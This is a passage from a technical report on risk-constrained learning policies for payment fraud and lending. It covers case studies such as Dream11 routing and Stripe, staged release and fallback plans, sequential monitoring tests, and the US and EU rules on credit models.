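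In *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, Shen and Kurshan (2020) studied a staffing limit in which a bank's fraud team can investigate only so many alerts a day and the system drops the rest. Their policy chose one of 11 score thresholds each hour. Its state included the hour and the capacity already used, much like the remaining-budget methods described earlier. It learned to start the day with high thresholds, lower them during business hours and raise them again in the evening.

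The test used card payments from October to December 2016, with a capacity of 500 alerts a day. Fraud stopped minus fraud missed came to $334,158 under the learned policy and $317,247 under the best fixed threshold, a gain of 5.3%. Shen and Kurshan report an average gain of 6%, but that figure is a difference in percentage points from the worst threshold.

This limit always holds because the system stops accepting alerts once it is full, but some of the dropped alerts may be real fraud. The capacity was generous, since it covered nearly a quarter of the roughly 2,100 payments a day and only about 31 payments a day were fraudulent. A busier bank would put more strain on the policy. It should also compare the policy with a simple queue in which staff always take the alert with the most money at risk.

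### Routing payments between gateways

The largest live test in this group was of payment routing at Dream11, a fantasy sports platform. Dream11 can send a customer's payment through any of several gateways, the companies that connect it to the banks, and the gateways' success rates change from hour to hour. Chaudhary, Rai and Gupta (2024), in *Maximizing Success Rate of Payment Routing using Non-stationary Bandits*, used bandit algorithms to choose the gateway, since one payment's route has little effect on the next payment.

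The best algorithm gave each gateway a score:

score = success rate over recent attempts + c · √(1 / N)

N is the number of recent attempts and c is a constant. The added term favours gateways the system has tried less often, so that it can detect when one recovers. In the published formulas, however, the window for each gateway reaches back until it contains the same number of attempts, so N is equal for all gateways and the term has no effect. The live version may have counted attempts differently.

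The platform ran the test in 2023 on about 240 million payments over 60 days. It randomly assigned about 10% of payments to its existing rules and 30% to each of three algorithms. The best algorithm raised the success rate by 0.92% over one month, and by about 10% while a gateway was failing. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison such as New York's.

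The routing system had to respect several limits. Each gateway accepts only a certain number of payments per second, and traffic can surge to 100 times its usual level. The system also had to send each gateway a minimum number of payments set by contract, and comply with the card industry's data security standard, which restricted access to the payments database. None of these limits appears in the bandit formulas, so other parts of the system must handle them. Chaudhary and colleagues do not report whether the system stayed within every cap and met every minimum.

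An algorithm that maximises successful payments would send as few as possible to a gateway with a lower success rate, but the contractual minimums restrict this. If a contract promises a million payments a month to a gateway whose success rate is one percentage point below the best, keeping the promise causes 10,000 more payments to fail each month.

The reward also doesn't account for fraud, because a fraudulent payment that goes through counts as a success. In an invented example, gateway A completes 95% of payments and customers dispute 0.05% of those, while gateway B completes 96% and customers dispute 0.30%. The bandit would favor B because it completes more payments, but a limit of 0.1% on disputed payments would allow B only about 20% of the traffic. The algorithm receives data on successes within 30 seconds, whereas a dispute may take weeks, so it could exceed the limit long before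 it received data on any disputes.

### What payment companies describe now

More recent accounts come from companies that sell payment services and report their own figures. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, an undated guide, describes a contextual bandit that responds to a risky payment with the action that has the highest expected profit. It can block the payment, set a test to filter out bots or ask the card issuer to verify the customer. When an issuer declines a payment as too risky, the system retries it with an identity check if the expected recovery exceeds the cost. Stripe reports an average fraud reduction of 38%, with fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments blocked.

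Approving every payment with a positive expected profit can let through a lot of fraud. Suppose a good sale earns 20 and a fraudulent one loses 95, including the dispute fee. Approving a sale is then profitable on average if the probability of fraud is below about 17%. But card networks put a business into a monitoring programme with rising penalties if its overall dispute rate exceeds their threshold. According to Stripe, a business near the threshold can choose to block more kinds of suspicious payment. The business has to notice in time that it needs to change this setting.

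The dispute rate can also fall without fraud falling. Stripe lets businesses automatically refund a customer who has complained but not yet formally disputed the payment, and the networks do not count these refunds as disputes. A firm that monitors only its official dispute rate could therefore miss a rise in fraud, so it should count these refunds too.

*How we built an AI payment optimization system* (Linder, 2026) describes more than 200 live experiments running at once at the payment company Checkout.com, each with its own control group. AI agents propose changes and state the expected effect on fraud, and a payments expert approves each one. An experiment starts small and expands only if it passes statistical checks, and staff can reverse it within seconds. Linder does not state how much fraud an experiment may add. Even if each experiment had a limit, the total would need its own, because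 50 successful experiments that each add 0.002 percentage points of fraud would together add 0.1 points.

### Which limits the systems enforce

| System | Limit | Treatment | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 2025 | Minimum precision; more fraud stopped early than late | Prices in the reward | None in the published results for the human-written reward |
| Qu and colleagues, 2026 | The same | Prices in the reward | Early blocking: earlier policy at one of three recall levels, new policy at none |
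| Vimal and colleagues | None | Fraud and declines lower the reward | Nothing to count |
| Shen and Kurshan | 500 alerts a day | The system drops further alerts | Ruled out |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Caps and minimums for each gateway | Outside the bandit formulas | Not reported |
| Stripe | Card networks' dispute thresholds | Expected profit, plus a setting that the business can change | Not reported |
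| Linder | No figure given | Statistical checks and human approval | Not reported |

Only the alert system clearly enforces a numerical limit, which is on the investigators' workload. Dream11 may enforce its gateway caps, but the published account doesn't show that it does. No system has been shown to keep fraud or disputes below a stated level. Most apply a penalty for them, which stays the same when the limit is exceeded, until someone changes it. These studies, like the lending studies, were not selected systematically, so stricter systems may exist.

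*Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes Instagram's system against abusive accounts, which comes closer to what a payment firm would need. Staff set a budget for each kind of harm to ordinary users, such as lost days of activity, and the program solves for the reward weights that fit those budgets. When staff saw signs that the system was too harsh on users of the mobile website, they added a budget for that harm and solved for the weights again. A payment firm could do the same with a budget for disputes, if it allowed for the weeks that disputes take to arrive.

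## Releasing the policy and watching its limits

Disputes and defaults arrive so late that a firm has to release a policy before it knows whether the policy will stay within its risk limit. The firm can control how much money is at stake while it waits.

### Release in stages

The usual first stage is a shadow run. The policy receives live applications and proposes actions, and the shield checks them, but the lender still makes every real decision under its existing rules. A shadow run shows whether the inputs arrive on time, whether the approval rate matches the one in testing and how often the shield would intervene. It provides no evidence about defaults on loans that only the new policy would have made.

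Logging the policy's proposals without carrying them out also distorts the results when decisions depend on earlier ones. Suppose the policy proposes higher limits for 1,000 customers in January. The existing rules keep those limits unchanged, so in February the policy sees the same customers with the same low limits and proposes the same increases. By December the log may contain 12,000 proposed increases, although a live policy would have made 1,000. The lender should count customers instead of proposals, or carry each proposal forward in a simulated account. If the policy's state includes the remaining budget, the lender also has to simulate spending from that budget.

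Next, the policy makes real decisions for a small share of customers, up to a fixed amount of money. The lender should assign each customer to a policy at random and keep them on it, because one month's decision affects the next.

Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans of 5,000 each month under a 3% default limit. If the policy handles a 2% share, it makes 40 loans a month, of which about one will default. A trial this small can expose software faults, but it can't establish a default rate. The pass test described earlier requires about 2,640 loans, which would take five and a half years at this pace. At a 20% share, the lender reaches that number in under seven months, then waits another year for the last loans to mature. It can stop the trial's lending at 2,640 loans, which caps the amount lent at 13.2 million. If the true default rate turns out to be 6%, defaults exceed the limit by about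 0.4 million.

A release plan for this lender might look as follows, with invented thresholds.

| Stage | Share of applications | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 0% | No missing inputs for a month; the shield would change under 2% of proposals | None needed |
| Small trial | 2% | The nightly ledger agrees with the shield's running totals for three months | Any breach of an exact limit |
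| Larger trial | 20%, up to 2,640 loans | Upper bound on the default rate within 3% | An arrears alarm |
| General use | 80%, with the rest under the old rules | None | Any alarm |

The lender should write down these conditions, including the number of loans, before the first live decision. Otherwise staff who want the release to succeed can repeat the test every month until it passes, and a policy slightly over the limit will eventually pass.

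Every stage needs a fallback rule that can take over at once. The old lending rules are the natural choice, but they need maintenance. If nobody has run them for a year, a data feed they depend on may no longer exist. The lender should switch to the fallback on a planned day and check that decisions continue, that the running totals carry over and that customers still get any increase the lender promised them under the policy. The fallback should also need fewer inputs than the policy, since a missing input may be the reason for the switch.

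### Who may stop the policy

An automatic stop suits limits that a computer can check exactly, such as total exposure. For everything else, people have to decide when to stop, and waiting for a committee can lose more money than stopping by mistake. One sensible arrangement is to let any risk officer on duty switch to the fallback, but require two senior people, at least one of them from outside the team that built the policy, to switch back.

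In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank regulators say such people need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to bring about change. The last is easy to overlook, but an analyst who can write a critical report without being able to stop the system has little effect on a loss that grows every day.

Stopping the policy doesn't cancel the loans it has already made. A borrower who keeps to the contract normally keeps the loan, even if the lender's software was faulty. The default rate will therefore keep rising for months after a successful stop, as the last loans mature. Staff who don't expect this may conclude that the stop has failed. Staff should judge the fallback only by the loans it has made.

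A card lender has more room to reduce its risk, because it can often cut credit limits that customers haven't used. In the United States, it may have to explain these cuts. According to the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Regulation B, the federal rule on fair access to credit, treats an unfavourable change to an account's terms as "adverse action" unless it affects all or substantially all of a class of accounts. A fallback that cuts the limits of 5,000 selected customers may therefore require 5,000 notices giving reasons. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) makes an exception for action on an account that is inactive or in default.

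### What a slow signal costs

Suppose the lender is in general use when the true default rate on its new loans jumps from 3% to 6%, under the new policy and the old rules alike. The excess over the limit is

excess defaults = monthly lending × (true rate − limit) × months before the lender reacts

| Signal | Amount lent before the lender reacts | Expected defaults | Allowed by the limit | Excess |
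|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, after 12 months | 120 million | 7.2 million | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| Arrears, after 3 months | 30 million | 1.8 million | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |

Every month of delay adds 0.3 million. (These are the amounts of the loans that default. The loss is smaller if the lender recovers part of the money.)

The second row assumes that three-month arrears reliably predict defaults. In this example, 1% of loans are in arrears at three months when the final default rate is 3%, and 2% when it is 6%. A real lender can estimate this ratio from older loans, but its own policy can change it. If the policy starts offering low instalments for the first three months, early arrears will fall while defaults stay the same or rise. A learning program will find such offers quickly if its reward includes early arrears. It is safer to leave early arrears out of the reward,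 use them only for monitoring, and compare them with actual defaults when each month's loans are a year old.

In *PDx*, Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) describe the same delay in credit scores, which lenders commonly train to predict whether a borrower will be 90 days behind within twelve months. They tested four kinds of model on peer-to-peer, business and car loans. Ensembles of decision trees predicted best but needed frequent updates, while logistic regression and neural networks lost more accuracy over time. They propose training challenger models every month and replacing the current model whenever a challenger does better on later data.

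Replacing a score every month can improve the score but disrupt the policy that uses it. Suppose a group of customers has a predicted default probability of 4% under the old score and 5.5% under the new one, even though the customers have not changed. A shield with a 5% cut-off now refuses all of them, and the policy has never trained on the new scale. The lender should treat the policy as new whenever the score is replaced, and start again with a shadow run.

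### Why repeated checks need a sequential test

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed to be used once. If the lender applies it to each month's new loans and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Staff soon learn to ignore a test that gives false alarms this often.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks. It keeps a running score of how much better the data fit the bad rate than the good one. For arrears of 2% against 1%, the score starts at 1, and the lender multiplies it by

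0.02 / 0.01 = 2 for each loan in arrears at three months

0.98 / 0.99 ≈ 0.99 for each loan that is not

If the true rate is 1% and the loans are independent, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. If the true rate is 2%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 770 loans, which is less than half a month's lending.

In good times the plain version's score keeps shrinking, by a factor of about 500 a month here, so after one good year it would need roughly ten months of doubled arrears to climb back to 20. The standard fix, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, and the threshold determines how rare they are. At a threshold of 100,000, they are at least 100,000 loans apart on average, or about four years. Once arrears have doubled, the alarm takes about 2,900 loans to go off, or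 a month and a half. That raises the excess in the example from 0.9 million to about 1.3 million, a more realistic figure for a signal with some noise.

A test built to catch a doubling in arrears may miss a smaller rise. If arrears go from 1% to 1.4% (a default rate of 4.2%), the score still tends to shrink, and the alarm may not go off for years even though the lender is well over its limit. A second test designed for a smaller rise catches this, though more slowly.

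Early arrears are also more useful for detecting a problem than for proving compliance. The lender needed 2,640 mature loans to show that a policy with a 2.5% default rate meets a 3% limit. It needs about 8,000 loans to show the same thing from an arrears rate of 0.83% against a threshold of 1%, because there are fewer events to count.

All these calculations treat loans as independent, but a strike or a bank holiday can delay thousands of payments at once. Before relying on a threshold, the lender should run the test over several years of its own records and count the alarms.

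### A downturn or a faulty policy

When the alarm sounds, the lender can compare the policy's loans with those of customers still under the old rules to tell whether the policy has failed or the economy has changed. If arrears have doubled only among the policy's loans, the policy or its inputs are at fault, and the old rules are the right fallback. If arrears have doubled in both groups, going back to the old rules won't help, and the lender has to lend less to both.

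The comparison group has to be large enough to detect a doubling in arrears. With 5% of the loans, or 100 a month, the lender expects one loan in arrears in a normal month and two after a doubling, a difference too small to be useful evidence. With 20%, the lender expects 12 loans in arrears from three months of lending normally and 24 after a doubling. The lender can tighten lending in both groups during those three months, since that helps in either case.

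A constrained policy is especially exposed to a downturn because training pushes it to use its whole risk budget. If it runs at exactly 3% and every borrower's default probability rises by a tenth, it immediately reaches 3.3%. The trained policy in the investment-mandate test also broke its rules far more often in a crisis.

A lender can do a basic test by running the finished policy in its own simulator, without retraining, with all default probabilities multiplied by 1.1, then 1.5, then 2. The lender records the multiplier at which the policy first breaks each limit. If the policy breaks any limit at 1.1, the lender should retrain it with a lower budget before release.

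### Borrowers, fraudsters and bad inputs

People change their behavior once they can see what a policy rewards. Suppose a payment firm skips its identity check for payments under 50. If payments between 45 and 50 rise from 4% of the total to 12% within a month, somebody has probably found the threshold. In lending, a policy that raises credit limits after six on-time payments will attract some people who borrow elsewhere to make those payments. A sign of this is that more customers draw most of a new limit soon after getting it. If the share who do so within a month rises from one in ten to three in ten, the lender should stop those increases without waiting for defaults.

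The average fraud rate is a poor warning of new tactics because they often succeed in a small segment first. The firm can get a steady sample by running random identity checks on a small share of the payments that the policy would have passed without a check. Because the checks are random, fraudsters can't learn a pattern from them.

Corrupted inputs usually look different from changed behaviour. If a software update starts sending monthly income in a field for annual income, every value falls by a factor of twelve at the same hour. An economy doesn't do that. Many lenders compare the distribution of each input with the one in the training data through the population stability index (PSI):

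PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

The sum runs over bands of the input. If three income bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants in training and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, an index above 0.25 is a major shift.

The index catches broken data feeds but misses targeted fraud. If a fraud ring with forged payslips raises one income band's share of applicants from 1% to 1.5%, the index is about 0.002, which nobody would investigate. But if the lender funds all the fraudulent applicants and they all default, its default rate rises from 3% to almost 3.5%.

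The difference between random and deliberate errors also matters when the lender tests how the policy copes with disturbed inputs. Random errors of 5% in stated income push roughly as many applicants above a cut-off of 30,000 as below it. But applicants who know the cut-off will only overstate their income, and someone who earns 28,600 needs to overstate it by only 5% to pass. The lender should therefore test both random errors and the worst error within a plausible range, and measure the cost as well as the reward.

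The shield needs its own source of data. If it reads the balance from the same faulty feed as the policy, it will approve actions that break the risk limits whenever the incorrect balance makes them appear to comply.

### Several policies under one limit

A bank may have separate policies for cards, personal loans and overdrafts. Suppose each may lend up to 40 million and the bank's total limit is 100 million. If each has lent 36 million, every dashboard shows a margin of 4 million, but the bank is 8 million over its total limit. Similarly, a single customer may borrow 5,000 under each policy and owe 15,000 in total.

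Dividing the 100 million in advance prevents this, but it leaves room unused when one product has little demand. A central ledger that reserves room for each approval uses it all, but gives it out first come, first served, regardless of profit. The Lagrange multipliers from training are a better guide for dividing a limit on expected losses. If the multiplier is 1.5 for cards and 0.5 for personal loans, moving 1 million of permitted loss from loans to cards adds about 1 million to expected earnings. The bank can keep moving small amounts, retraining each time, until the multipliers are about equal.

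Not all tail limits can be split among policies this way. Suppose each of three policies has an independent 1% chance of losing 100 million in a year and otherwise loses nothing. Each is allowed a 1% chance of breaching its own cap of 20 million, so each complies. But the bank's chance of losing more than 60 million, the sum of the three caps, is 1 − 0.99³, or almost 3%. CVaR limits can be split. If the policies' CVaR limits all cover the same share of worst years and add up to the bank's limit, the bank stays within its limit as long as each policy stays within its own.

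Policies can also affect each other through the customer. Suppose the card policy raises a limit and the customer uses the card to pay the instalments on a personal loan. The loan policy then treats those payments as a sign of financial health and offers a larger loan, while each policy's own records look fine. Kushwaha and colleagues list constraints coupled across agents among the added difficulties of safe multi-agent learning, which they call a young field with many open problems. In the meantime, a bank can use its ledger, rather than the policies' own counts, to report each night what each customer owes on all products and what the bank has lent in total.

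The policies may also share an error. If all three use the same default score and it is too low for one group, they will all lend too much to that group at the same time. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for assessing such risk in aggregate as well as model by model, and mentions shared data, assumptions and methods as causes.

### When the shield intervenes more often

The intervention rate, the share of proposals that the shield blocks or changes, is available every day, long before any default. Suppose it has been 2% for months, or about 200 of 10,000 daily proposals. Chance alone would rarely push the daily count above 240, so a lasting rise to 500 has another cause. Counting interventions separately for each limit usually narrows down that cause.

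| Where the interventions have risen | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Total exposure, towards the end of a period | The budget is running out; compare with the same point in earlier periods |
| Predicted default, in every group of customers | Customers have become riskier, or the score has changed |
| Predicted default, in one group | A new kind of applicant, or people adapting to the policy |
| Maximum limit per customer | The policy has changed, or someone has changed the cap |
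| All limits at the same hour | A faulty input or software update |

The lender should also calculate the rate of shield interventions by value. If the shield changes 1% of proposals but those proposals account for 20% of the money, counting proposals alone greatly understates its effect. At very high rates, the shield effectively replaces the learned policy, as with the hopping robot whose backup controller made every move. The test results then no longer describe the system in use.

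A fall to zero in the shield's refusals also needs an explanation. The policy may have improved, it may have found risks that the risk model misses, or the shield may no longer be connected. To rule out a disconnected shield, the system sends it a test proposal every hour that it must refuse, such as a limit of 10 million for a fictitious customer, and stops granting credit if no refusal comes back.

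A policy that keeps learning in service can drive the intervention rate up further if it isn't penalized for interventions. The lender can avoid this by letting the policy learn in the background and releasing frozen versions, each of which goes through the stages again.

### US rules for a policy that keeps learning

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance isn't enforceable, and the regulators say they won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they still can for unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

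The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, and the footnote that sets out the exclusion doesn't define "agentic". Reinforcement learning textbooks call every learning program an agent, but a network that turns account data into a credit limit looks like a conventional model. A bank would be unwise to claim the exclusion just because its program is called an agent, especially since the regulators expect suitable controls on excluded systems too. The guidance also doesn't count simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no statistical basis as models. A shield that adds up exposures therefore falls outside the guidance, while one that uses a predicted default probability contains a model.

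Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs to start earlier, the guidance suggests limits on use or closer monitoring, much like a capped trial. How often to validate again depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance gives no number, so the bank has to choose its own trigger, especially for a policy that updates itself every night and soon differs from the one the bank validated. The bank could keep a fixed set of 10,000 past applications and validate again once the policy decides more than 1% of them differently from the last validated version. Comparing each version only with the previous day's could miss gradual change, because a policy that changes 0.2% of these decisions a day may have changed 6% of them after a month.

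These expectations may change again. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and announces an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI.

Regulation B sets binding rules on credit refusals. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify a consumer of its decision, and a refused applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and forbids leaving out any principal reason. If the system has several components, the reasons must come from the one the applicant failed. The lender must also disclose an automatic ground for refusal as such.

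This applies to a policy with a shield. If the policy approves a loan but the shield refuses it because the lender has reached its exposure limit, a letter that blames the applicant's income would be false. If a random draw decides the refusal, the lender has no truthful reason about the applicant to put in the letter. That is a strong argument for using random draws only to decide who gets more than the ordinary rules would offer.

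If the policy keeps learning, the reasons for a refusal become harder to reconstruct. For example, the commentary allows lenders to find the reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, but those averages change whenever the policy does. The lender should therefore either store the policy's version, the inputs, any random draw and the shield's response for each decision, or work out the reasons at the moment of refusal.

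In the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices, including one on decisions based on complex algorithms. The regulation and its commentary remained. The bureau also said it would reduce its enforcement and noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

These notice rules mostly do not cover declined card payments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, refusing to authorise a transaction at the point of sale is not adverse action unless it amounts to closing the account, worsening the terms for selected customers or refusing a higher credit limit.

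### The EU AI Act on credit and fraud

The AI Act puts the heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms, and most likely a policy that sets a person's credit limit. Systems used for loans to companies are not in this class. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July. The new date for credit systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

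The Act's 2024 text makes an exception for AI systems used to detect financial fraud, so a policy that only blocks suspicious payments isn't high-risk under the credit heading. A firm that sells on instalments shouldn't count on the exception if it uses one policy to refuse customers for fraud risk and credit risk together. Keeping the two decisions in separate components makes both the legal position and the reasons for refusal clearer.

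A lender may still have the duties even if a member of staff makes the final decision. The Act has exceptions for systems that only prepare an assessment, but a clause reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* removes them whenever a listed system profiles people. Predicting a person's repayment from personal data is clearly profiling. A trial on real applicants is also unlikely to be exempt, because the Act exempts testing before a system goes into service but not testing in real-world conditions.

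The 2024 text has two provisions for systems that continue to learn. The developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. In lending, this risk includes missing repayment records for groups that the policy refuses. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system also needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. For instance, a lender could document that the policy retrains monthly on the same inputs under the same 3% limit, and that a version goes live only if it passes a stated test. Adding a new data source would fall outside that description. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the July amendments in the text, so a firm can check the current wording of both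 provisions.

Systems in use before the new date have a grace period, which under the 2024 text ends when their design changes significantly. It is uncertain whether months of continued learning count as such a change, so a lender that relies on the grace period would be safer with a frozen policy.

Providers must also monitor their systems after release. According to the recital reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, this is particularly important for systems that continue to learn, and providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination could therefore be reportable, but a default rate above the lender's own limit isn't. Monitoring only losses would miss the harms that matter most under the Act, so the lender should also track approval rates and errors by group.

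Banks may be able to build the required monitoring into their existing arrangements. Article 72 (ai-act-law.eu) allows this for financial institutions already subject to EU rules on internal governance, if the protection is equivalent. The European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. Instead, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, it must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit systems begin.
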